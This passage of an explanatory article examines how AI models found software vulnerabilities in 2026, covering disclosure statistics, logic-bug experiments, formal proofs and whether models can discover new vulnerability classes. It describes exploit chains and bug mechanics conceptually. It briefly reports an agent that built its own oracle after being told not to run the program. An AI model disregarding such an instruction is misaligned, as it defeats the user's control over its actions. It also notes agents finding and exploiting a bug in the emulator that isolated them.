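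The models judge seriousness less reliably than they judge whether a bug exists. In Anthropic's figures from May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. By November, among reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure list, the reviewing firms had given a high or critical rating to 96% of those that Claude had rated that way. Much of this improvement may come from selection, because the list covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while the May figure includes false alarms.

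Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. It also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and blamed press outlets for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. In November, still only 12% of the reported bugs had been patched. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding so that people can later check that it hasn't altered the details, but the hash doesn't help anyone judge a finding that is still secret. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined the findings that Anthropic had revealed and counted 18 real bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

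The strongest confirmation comes from the software's developers. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber supplied reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated them high severity.

### What maintainers receive

People long complained that AI-written bug reports were worthless. Fort says that such reports ended the bug bounty programme of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Anthropic says that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" but now receive high-quality reports. It attributes the change to better models, citing the rise in CyberGym scores.

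Good reports also take time to handle. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers who describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, that shows a steep rise in CVE records. OpenAI says Linux maintainers are moving quickly to patch the bugs its pipeline finds, which it reports with a proposed fix.

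In response to the backlog, Anthropic lets projects sign up for its *OSS Scanner*, which sends them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs, and acknowledges that many others can't. Skipping the review gets reports out sooner, but leaves maintainers to catch the false ones.

### Why are so many of the bugs memory errors?

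The bugs that agents find are more often memory corruption and less often injection than those in CVE records overall. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared about 185 vulnerabilities credited to AI with all CVE records from 2026. Verma works for Securin, which sells vulnerability management. The article is inconsistent about memory corruption, which it puts at 50.1% of the AI-found weaknesses in the summary and 57.7% in the main text. Both figures are about three times the share in the full set. Injection, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, makes up around 4% of the AI-found weaknesses and 20% or more of the rest.

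Anthropic's list provides a check, though some of the same bugs probably appear in both sets. On 2 November, 65 of its 95 CVE records with a bug class (68%) were out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes or uses of freed memory. Only three were SQL or similar query injections, and one was cross-site scripting, the most common class in MITRE's data.

This result would be strange if agents mainly found the most familiar classes, because few mistakes are better documented than cross-site scripting. The choice of programs explains much of it. About 79 of the 95 records come from projects written mainly in C or C++, where a programmer can easily misuse memory, and 64 of those 79 are memory errors. Only one of the other 16, which come from projects in languages such as PHP, Go and JavaScript, is a memory error.

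The way agents check their guesses probably contributes too. One entry for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, gives the location of the overflow as a line in the memory checker's own source code, so the title was evidently copied from a crash report. A search that rewards crashes will find more bugs that cause crashes, whether or not the model is better at recognising them. But people also find many memory errors in C programs, so to know how much the checker adds, we would need to compare these results with the kinds of bugs people find in the same projects.

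The cryptographic library wolfSSL helps distinguish crashes from other ways of confirming a bug. It accounts for 13 of the records, only six of which are memory errors. The other seven are cryptographic failures that don't crash the program, such as accepting a forged signature or an invalid certificate. But public standards specify what such a library must reject, so an agent can construct a forgery and see whether the library accepts it.

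An agent has less information to work with when a program has its own rules about who may do what, but the list includes bugs involving such rules. Of the 15 records from PHP, Go, JavaScript, Java and Ruby projects, four concern users who could bypass a login or act without the right permission. One gave a key for one code repository access to data in another, a mistake much like showing a customer somebody else's invoice.

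## What happens with bugs that match no common pattern?

The invoice handler from earlier looks normal and never crashes. It is faulty only because it breaks the rule that customers may read only their own invoices. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) divides the rules that programs can break into universal ones, such as memory safety, and ones specific to a single program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The invoice rule is of the second kind, since another shop might not have it.

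A model can't learn from articles about missing ownership checks that this shop's invoices are private, so it has to work that out from the code. In 2001, Engler and colleagues considered unknown rules like this one a major obstacle to finding bugs. A new experiment gives some idea of how much such rules limit language models.

### Twenty-one old logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers collected 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG library image-png, and four from compression programs (three from zstd and one from Brotli).

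The model received the source code from before the repair but not the patch. In each run it could submit up to 1,000 inputs, and afterwards a grader ran them on both the old and the repaired version. The bug counted as found if any input produced a different output or return value in the two versions. For example, an image that the old version decoded wrongly and the repaired version decoded correctly would count, even though neither version crashes. Each method had three runs per bug and needed to succeed in only one.

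The simplest method is agentic code review, in which the model reads the code, guesses what could be wrong and tests its guesses. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step, in ordinary language, that the code always obeys a rule. A step it can't justify points to a possible bug. In the fuzzing trials, the model supplied checks and a fuzzer looked for inputs that made the code fail them. Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of its input, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and solves them to get a concrete input that follows that path.

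The researchers tested every method twice with Claude Mythos 5, once with only the code and once with the broken invariant as well:

| Method | Found without the invariant | Found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The model itself did better than the last figure indicates. It spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the code for the symbolic execution trial, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

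An input can also reveal a difference by luck, and a model had up to 3,000 tries per bug across three runs. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. That seems fair for most of the bugs, because the fuzzer, which relies much more on luck, found nothing without the invariant.

### Inferring the rule and finding where it breaks

Suppose a model finds a logic bug only if it first thinks of the right rule and then finds an input that breaks it:

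P(find) = P(right rule) × P(breaking input | right rule).

From the trials with the invariant, we estimate the last factor, the chance that Mythos 5 finds a violation once it knows the rule, at 20/21 for code review and 21/21 for proofs. Dividing the results without the invariant by these figures, we estimate that the model thought of the right rule for about 55% of the bugs in code review and 38% in the proofs. By this estimate, most of its failures came from not thinking of the rule.

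However, an invariant also points a model to the relevant code, such as the function whose return value it describes. The earlier tests by Fort and Semgrep showed that bugs are much easier to recognize once somebody has located them. The gap between 11 and 20 therefore reflects the help of knowing both the rule and where to look. To separate the two, researchers could give the model twenty plausible rules for different parts of the program, only one of which the code breaks.

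The score without the invariant also counts only bugs in the set. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian news report on the study, says the models and methods found 316 other distinct bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. Some runs that scored nothing may therefore have correctly inferred a rule and found a real violation of it other than the one in the test.

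With only 21 bugs, finding 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 74%. The difference between code review and proofs without the invariant could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 11 to 20 is much less likely to be due to chance. Rules are also unusually easy to infer for these four projects. PNG, zstd and Brotli files follow published specifications, SQL has a public standard, and compressing a file and then decompressing it should obviously return the original. None of these programs has to keep different customers' records separate.

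### Better models, or models that remember?

Nine models reviewed code without being given the invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the best score rose from one to 15 in little over a year.

The bugs are public, and some are ten years old. The researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code, to test whether it remembered them. According to Antipov, newer models remember some of the old bugs, so part of the rise may come from memory. If skill had stayed at Opus 4.5's level, Mythos 5.2 would have had to solve ten of the remaining 16 bugs from memory.

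Memory could help more in the logic-bug study, where having the rule was nearly enough, than in CyberGym, where an agent given a full description and the fix still usually failed to trigger the bug. A model that has memorized one line of a changelog, such as a note that a certain query used to return too many rows, in effect already has the rule. So even vague memories might have raised the scores, but they can't explain the gap between the two conditions, because both used the same model.

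### New logic bugs in macOS, Linux, Rust and Caliptra

The researchers also looked for undiscovered bugs, which no model could have memorized. Antipov describes bugs found in four systems. One was in a helper program that the macOS file manager uses and that runs with full administrator rights. The bug let any user change who owned system files and use that to take complete control of the machine. Apple's new hardware protections for memory didn't help, because the attack doesn't misuse memory. Apple has fixed the bug and attributed it to a race condition, a mistake in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

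The second was in Caliptra, an open design for a hardware security module. An attacker could replace the firmware after the module had checked it but before the module loaded it. The developers have fixed this too.

The proof method found more than a hundred errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier must reject any program that could do harm. One error, from 2020, let an ordinary user gain full control. The verifier applied the rule that a certain pointer is never zero. That rule is correct when a program compares the whole 64-bit value with zero, but the verifier also applied it when a program compared only 32 of the bits. Those 32 bits can all be zero when the whole value isn't, just as 4,000 ends in three zeros, so the verifier let through a dangerous memory read.

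The fourth system was the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The researchers found several dozen cases in which the compiler accepted code that breaks Rust's type rules. In one case, the accepted program reads stack memory it has already released.

These are serious bugs in carefully reviewed software, but the rules they break are easier to learn than the invoice rule. A verifier's purpose is to reject unsafe programs, and Rust's memory guarantees are public. Two of the four bugs also belong to documented classes. Apple's is a race condition, and Caliptra's is a mistake that security engineers have long called "time of check to time of use". A model could have been looking for these classes when it found those two bugs.

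### Does a detector need an oracle?

*Mythos and its impact on security* summarises an argument by the security writer Neil Madden about Anthropic's April 2026 Mythos announcement. Madden thinks language models can clearly propose bugs, and that the important technical question is whether they can validate them reliably. Tools such as AddressSanitizer, a widely used memory checker, filter out false reports. He therefore expects models to do best on bugs for which a sanitizer, type system or test gives a strong automatic signal, and to have much more difficulty with subtle logic flaws.

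Anthropic's own researchers relied on the same advantage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons for concentrating on memory errors, including that they are especially easy to verify. The team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Semgrep's *Mythos* similarly argues that a working exploit proves a report is real, even if the model produces many false reports. It quotes an engineer whose agent built its own oracle after being told not to run the program.

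An oracle for a universal rule, such as never writing outside a buffer, can also catch a bug with a unique cause. FFmpeg, a video library, had such a bug for 16 years. It numbers the slices of each frame and uses 65,535 to mark positions that have no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536, one slice has the same number as the marker. The program then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its buffer. The cause is specific to FFmpeg, but any memory checker will report the bad write. Fuzzers with such checkers missed the bug for years because they never produced the right frame, but Claude Mythos Preview found it.

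The logic-bug study supports part of Madden's argument, because the methods that relied on an automatic tool to detect the violation did very badly, even when they had the invariant. But a model without such a tool still found half the bugs by reading code, and a newer model found 15 of 21. Madden's expectation that logic flaws would be much harder to find is therefore already less true than it was in April.

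The study is less informative about validation. The grader compared each result with the repaired version, which is an excellent oracle but exists only because the bugs are old. A model searching current software would have no repaired version to compare against. We also don't know how many submitted inputs were useless, so we can't tell how many false reports a developer would have had to read for each real bug.

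*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and uses to infer a property that should always hold. The agent then writes a test that tries many inputs. If the test fails, it assesses whether the code or the property is wrong before reporting a bug. In one case, the agent tested a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random samples from the Wald distribution. It used the mathematical fact that every sample must be positive, and the test showed that the function produced negative ones.

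The agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, filed 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. When the model ranked its own reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. The reports covered bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities, and the model is now old. Still, 56% is far below the Firefox team's confirmation rate of 112 out of 112, and the difference is roughly what we would expect if Madden is right.

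One false report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter, which for some years returned a day that isn't a Sunday. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

People can sometimes build an oracle for one family of logic bugs. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents one for failures of site isolation, the browser feature that keeps different websites' data apart. In *Finding Bugs* (2026), matklad tried to find a known bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, an old version of the library returned only `b`, although the whole text matches. Someone else's general fuzzer had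 missed this because it could not recognise a wrong match. matklad recommends comparing a fast program's output with that of a slow, simple program known to give right answers. matklad's own fuzzer found a different bug and then the intended one, though matklad had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the remaining disadvantage may be smaller than Madden thought. LWN's *Firefox* quotes the company as saying it had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. That is strong evidence about Firefox, whose developers know its rules and can quickly reject a mistaken report. But a count of found bugs doesn't show which ones the model missed.

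### A guard with an exception

Familiar code can hide a bug as well as reveal one. Benjamin Livshits describes an example in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, taken from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices, checks that the format of the pixels it receives suits the colours it expects. Much simplified, the check is:

```c
bool is_proper(format fmt, space cs) {
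    if (fmt.model == PT_ANY) return true;
    return fmt.model == cs.model;
}
```

If the colour models match, the number of channels normally matches too (a red-green-blue image has three). But `PT_ANY` is a wildcard, and the function accepts it without comparing anything. An attacker can therefore supply a colour profile that specifies 13 channels where the library expects one. At first the program only stores the two numbers, which is harmless. Later, a function in another file uses the larger number to read 13 times from a buffer meant for a four-byte pixel.

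A reader who follows the usual path through the code sees a validation step before a memory operation, normally a sign of safe code. Livshits thinks this is why a model would judge the code safe. A detector that has learned the cruder rule that any check means safe code would make the same mistake. A fuzzer could in principle trigger the bad read, but it gets no signal of progress when the two numbers first differ, so nothing directs it to keep working on that input.

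CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, deals with this by making a model write down why it thinks code is safe. Here the reason would be:

```c
assert(fmt.channels == cs.channels);
```

The program stops if this condition is ever false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes it false, favoring inputs that come closer. If it finds one, either the code has a bug or the model got the rule wrong, and the model must determine which. Livshits reports that the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agents on two benchmarks, and that it also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed.

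These results look better than those in Anthropic's study, where fuzzing with the invariant found a single bug. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of rule being checked. CODE-AUGUR's invariants are mostly simple local conditions, such as limits on integers and array sizes, which a program can check in one line. A check that a complicated SQL query returned the right rows is harder to write, because it needs the right answer to compare against.

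An invariant written as an assertion can also catch variants of a bug. In GPSD, a program that reads satellite positioning devices, CODE-AUGUR inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of an array. After a buffer overflow, the maintainers fixed the one function that had failed, and the memory checkers stopped reporting errors. The assertion kept failing because about ten other drivers still copied unchecked values into the same variable. But if the model misunderstands a component, its assertion will record that mistake in the source code, where later readers may trust it.

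### Proofs instead of patterns

Formal verification goes further and tries to prove that a program obeys a rule for every permitted input. If W is the set of inputs and φ is the rule, the claim is

for all w in W, φ(P, w) holds.

Attempting such a proof can reveal bugs without any knowledge of past ones. For example, to prove that the unchecked copy never overflows, we would have to show that the text is shorter than 24 characters whenever the program reaches `strcpy`. We get stuck because nothing in the function guarantees this, and that missing guarantee is the bug. We can also get stuck on a correct program if nobody has thought of the right argument.

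Until recently, experts needed years to produce such proofs for a single system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries already in Google's OSS-Fuzz. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and had Claude prove them in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

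While writing the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Fuzzers had been running these same tests with memory checkers attached, so they had a suitable oracle, but they never tried an input that triggered the bugs. The proofs also exposed some logic errors, presumably where a test already contained an assertion about the correct result.

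According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 MB. It guarantees that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is narrower than a guarantee that the libraries are secure. For example, the invoice handler would meet it while giving everyone access to every customer's invoices.

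The proofs are also limited to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, which most servers don't use. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof about a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common but have instructions that are harder to model, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

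A more demanding specification would cover logic bugs. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the public standard for its format, which covers correct output as well as the absence of crashes. But that standard already existed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof establishes only what is stated in its specification and model. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the logic-bug study supports their argument. In that study, informal proofs found all 21 bugs with the invariant and only eight without it.

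For the invoice handler, the specification is a single line:

if show_invoice(u, i) returns invoice i, then owner(i) = u.

A proof would fail immediately, because the owner appears nowhere in the handler. The shop's programmers could have written that line in a minute, but if they had thought of it, they would probably have written the check too.

### Access control in web software

Missing checks of this kind are common. Helme counts nearly twice as many CVE records for missing authorization as for out-of-bounds writes and uses of freed memory combined.

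Agents have found a few such bugs, including some on Anthropic's public list, but nobody knows how many they overlooked. WorkOS sells sign-in and user-management software, and its *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) reports that a prompt found serious logic vulnerabilities in the company's own code that automatic tools and manual reviews had missed. WorkOS says bugs of this sort would normally take an experienced researcher days to find. A company checking its own code can also tell at once whether the access described in a bug report is forbidden or intended.

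A crude automatic test for access control is to log in as two different customers, request the same pages, and flag every page that both can read. Suppose a site has 200 pages, of which 150 are meant for all customers and 50 are private, and three of the private ones lack an ownership check. The test flags 153 pages, only three of them vulnerable, so its precision is about 2%. If somebody supplies a list of the private pages, the same test flags just those three. (These numbers are invented.)

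A model can guess much of that list. The word "invoice" in a function's name strongly suggests that the data are private, as most programmers would also conclude. The name `show_item` gives no such hint, so the model would have to look at what the table contains. But even the guess about invoices would be wrong on an internal site where every employee may read every invoice. A model that reported the handler there would be making the same kind of mistake as the agent that expected Easter to fall on a Sunday.

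## Can a model discover a new kind of vulnerability?

To find the bug in the invoice handler, a model has to work out a rule that applies to only one shop. Occasionally somebody discovers a rule that thousands of programs break and that nobody had thought to state. If models only recognise familiar mistakes, they should never discover such a rule.

Most finds are *new instances*, which are previously unreported bugs of a known class. One example is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in April 2026. An AI-powered tool found it in about an hour, and according to daily.dev it belongs to the same class as Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw from 2022.

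A *new combination* joins known steps in a way that nobody has written down. One example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found. When some data go missing on a network, the receiver tells the sender which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD never checked where a reported stretch began, which was usually harmless. Another part of the code could write through a null pointer, but only if one number was both below a certain value and above a higher one. An attacker could meet both conditions because OpenBSD compared numbers by subtracting them, which gives the wrong sign when they are more than about two billion apart, and the missing check let the attacker supply such a number. Missing checks, integer overflows and null pointers are all textbook mistakes, but this flaw needed all three.

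A *new class* is a type of mistake that nobody had described as dangerous. Once somebody does, reviewers have to recheck code they used to pass as safe.

### Format strings and Spectre

Both of these lines of C print a name:

```c
printf("%s", name);
printf(name);
```

The first argument of `printf` is a format, which is text that can contain directives starting with a percent sign. The first line has a fixed format that prints the name as plain text. The second line uses the name as the format. One directive makes `printf` store a number in memory, so if outsiders can choose the name, they can include that directive and corrupt the program's memory. Until about 2000, many programmers considered the second line untidy at worst, because a name containing a percent sign might come out garbled.

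The directive had been in the C standard since 1989. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin crashed a Unix program through a mistake of this type in their early fuzzing experiments, but treated it as one more reliability bug. In 1999, a post on a security mailing list described an attack of this kind on a file server. The danger became widely known in June 2000, after an attack on another file server, WU-FTPD, and within months people had found the same mistake in many other programs.

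Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, affects code that looks even more innocent:

```c
if (i < length)
    value = table[items[i]];
```

Under the rules of C, this code never reads past the end of `items`, assuming that `i` can't be negative. But a modern processor may guess the result of the check before it's known, continue executing, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still affects which data are in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker who times later reads can sometimes infer what the processor read during the discarded work, even if it was secret.

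Processors had run ahead like this since the 1990s, and researchers had published cache-timing attacks more than a decade before Spectre. So Spectre also combined known parts, and there is no sharp line between a new combination and a new class. The main difference is how much software the discovery affects. The OpenBSD flaw was in one piece of networking code, while Spectre showed that bounds checks in all sorts of programs could fail to protect data.

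### Why an older classifier had to miss them

In both cases, experts relabelled unchanged code from safe to vulnerable. This is concept shift, a change in P(y|x), although the code was dangerous before its label changed. `printf(name)` was dangerous from the start. The bounds check was safe on older processors and became unsafe when chips began executing instructions speculatively, about two decades before anyone relabelled it.

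Suppose a classifier trained in 1999 perfectly reproduces the labels of that time. If some of those labels later change, its error rate on the new labels equals the share of code that was relabelled, and all of its errors are on the new class. If one function in a thousand is relabelled, the classifier is still 99.9% accurate, but it finds none of the new bugs. More training data from 1999 would only have strengthened its prediction that `printf(name)` was safe.

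In Ben-David's bound, this failure appears entirely in the last term, λ. The code is the same before and after the discovery, so the distance between the two mixes is zero. But any single rule must be wrong about each relabelled piece of code either before or after the discovery, so λ is at least c.

A system that reasons about what code does could have discovered format string vulnerabilities from the C manual alone. According to the manual, `printf` follows directives in its first argument, and one of them writes to memory. A reader who asked who controls that argument and what it can make the function do would have identified the whole class of vulnerability. Security engineers already knew the broader principle that outsiders must not supply instructions for a program to carry out.

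A fuzzer could also find single cases, because the bad write often causes a crash. But as the Wisconsin experiments showed, people can find an instance of a new class without noticing that the class exists.

Spectre was much harder, because the program never crashes or gives a wrong answer. The relevant rule is that an attacker should observe the same thing whatever the secret is. For any public input w and any two secrets s and s′,

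O(w, s) = O(w, s′),

where O is everything the attacker can observe. If O includes only what the program prints, the bounds check passes. If it also includes the time that later reads take on a processor that runs ahead, the check can fail. The discovery therefore lay in a better description of the machine, and a system that studied only the program's source code could not have made it. Processor manuals and papers on cache timing did contain useful clues.

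### New chains of familiar flaws

A language model can read manuals and papers in addition to code, so it at least has access to that kind of evidence. The 2026 finds show how well models combine such material.

Carlini and colleagues compared how well two models could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The flaws were the same, so the improvement was in exploiting them, not in recognising more types of bug.

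Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed in the lab. Anthropic says the attacks show that the model can build "sophisticated, multi-step exploits". The table is based on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

| Target | What the attack does | What the attacker needs |
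|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's protections | One visit to a web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | One visit to a web page |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection |
| Windows | Crashes a server | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests |
| Linux | Takes full control over the network | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections |

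The Chrome attack used four flaws in turn. The first corrupted memory in the JavaScript engine, and the second let the attacker escape the barrier around that engine. The third was a race condition that revealed the memory layout of a more privileged part of the browser, and the fourth was a use-after-free. At least three of the four are well-documented types of flaw.

This is an impressive new combination. The 956 weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue allow about 835 billion ordered sequences of four. Nearly all of those sequences would make no sense, but no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the useful ones. The overall plan is familiar, though. Published attacks on browsers have long started in the part that handles web pages and then moved to a more privileged part, so the model didn't have to invent the stages, but it did have to find a flaw for each one and fit the flaws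 together.

Anthropic says the work took only an initial prompt and little human involvement. The Hacker News notes that the company doesn't say what people did at each step, so we can't tell how much of each chain was the model's work. The flaws are easier to verify. Anthropic says Google fixed 62 high or critical Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, and Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of them.

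### The PHP flaws

The same month, governments warned website owners about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another company, Wiz, independently found both.

Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, quotes Wiz as saying that demonstrating an attack took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", and reports that the flaws had existed for decades. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* instead calls one of them a two-year-old bug that had stumped developers, and says that researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Both ages could be right if developers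 first noticed an old flaw two years ago without understanding how serious it was.

If so, much of the novelty was in the route from a known malfunction to control of a server, which makes this a new combination. The danger is enormous because so many sites run PHP, but that doesn't make the type of flaw new. Fixing the two flaws also required changes to PHP itself, whereas a new class would have given programmers a reason to search for the same mistake in other languages.

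### New techniques for old flaws

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced new methods of attack, which are distinct from new kinds of vulnerability. OpenNET reports that the agents developed and used at least ten previously unknown techniques for exploiting the kernel and getting around its defences. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) gives the same figure.

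A new technique for exploiting flaws is not a new class of flaw. In 1997, for example, a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that attackers could still exploit a buffer overflow on a system that blocked code in the overflowed memory from running. The technique was new, but the underlying mistake was a copy with no length check, as before. New techniques can still matter for detection, because they may turn a weakness that a defence had made harmless back into a vulnerability.

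Models seem to have improved at this during the year. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, studied exploits that models wrote in January for QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. None broke a protection mechanism in a new, general way. They used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the targets differ and a previously unknown technique isn't necessarily a general way to break a protection mechanism.

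Still, the ten techniques are the best available answer to Ptacek's colleague, who doubted that agents could work out methods that experts had never written down. Researchers may already have known some of the ten and kept them secret. Those techniques would be less original, but the model could hardly have learned unpublished methods from its training data.

An agent in the same project found a bug by investigating repeated, unexpected crashes as it tried to exploit a kernel flaw. It traced the crashes to QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test machine, and reported that bug as well. Another agent later wrote an exploit for it. The first agent had looked for a cause in the layer beneath the program it was studying, which is also where the cause of Spectre lay. But a bug in an emulator can be fixed there, and nothing suggests that this one belonged to a new class.

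The nearest candidate for a new class may be the "HTTP/2 Bomb", which The Hacker News (2026) includes in a list of OpenAI's findings. It can disable several web servers, including NGINX, Apache and Microsoft's IIS. Different teams wrote these programs, so the problem presumably comes from the HTTP/2 protocol or from an assumption that all the teams made about it. A new class would begin this way, but attacks that overwhelm a server are an old type, and people had already found others that exploit HTTP/2. Unless this one depends on a danger that nobody had described, it is a new technique within a known class.

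### Mozilla's comparison with human researchers

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says there is no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also says that Mozilla hasn't seen any bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

Taken literally, the first statement would mean that the model can discover new classes of vulnerability, since people discovered format-string bugs and Spectre. Mozilla's evidence doesn't show that. Mozilla had compared the model's finds in Firefox with the kinds of bug that people had reported over many years, which were known by then. A model could match people at finding every known kind of bug without being able to discover a new one.

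The second statement doesn't rule out a model finding a new class of vulnerability, since elite human researchers have found new classes before. The statement is also hard to test, because a bug often looks easy to find once somebody has explained it.

Some commentators expect future models to reveal "entirely new forms of vulnerabilities" that people can't understand. Mozilla disagrees because its programmers design Firefox's code for people to understand, according to a reader of LWN (2026) who quotes and summarises Mozilla's post. But Mozilla also warns, in a passage quoted in a comment under Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension and their bugs may become more complex.

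### What would count as a new class?

None of the discoveries described here changed the rule for judging code the way format strings or Spectre did. But this is weak evidence that models can't discover such a rule, because many of the systems that check their findings would reject it. If an agent had reported the bounds check above as a vulnerability in 2016, a memory checker would have found nothing wrong, a benchmark would have counted a false alarm, and a second model asked to verify the report would probably have rejected it. OpenAI's Linux test is less likely to reject a new kind of vulnerability, since it accepts any flaw that gives an attacker full control.

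Even a confirmed new kind of vulnerability might not look new in the CVE records for years. MITRE didn't add dedicated entries for flaws like Spectre to its list of weakness types until 2024, six years after researchers published Spectre.

To credit a model with discovering a new class of vulnerability, we would need an explanation of why code that competent reviewers had accepted is unsafe, and a demonstration that the danger is real. We should then be able to use the same explanation to find flaws in programs written by unrelated teams. We would also need to search earlier publications and find no description of the danger. Finally, we would need to confirm from the record of the model's work that the idea came from the model and not from a person's prompt.

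Researchers could also test this by training a model only on text from before a class of vulnerability became known, giving it the manuals available at the time, and asking what could go wrong with code that everyone considered safe. They would need to choose the cutoff date carefully. For Spectre, the end of 2017 would be too late, because the researcher Anders Fogh had published a blog post that July about a failed attempt at a closely related attack.

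## What is left after the familiar bugs have been found?

A detector that is good at finding familiar bugs gradually runs out of them. Developers fix the bugs it finds, so the bugs left for the next search are ones it has already missed.

Suppose a program has 900 familiar bugs and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a detector finds 80% of the familiar ones and 20% of the others. Developers fix everything it finds, and the detector searches again with the same two recalls. (These numbers are invented.)

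| Pass | Familiar bugs before | Unfamiliar bugs before | Unfamiliar share | Bugs found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 740 | 74% |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 31% | 160 | 62% |
| 3 | 36 | 64 | 64% | 42 | 42% |

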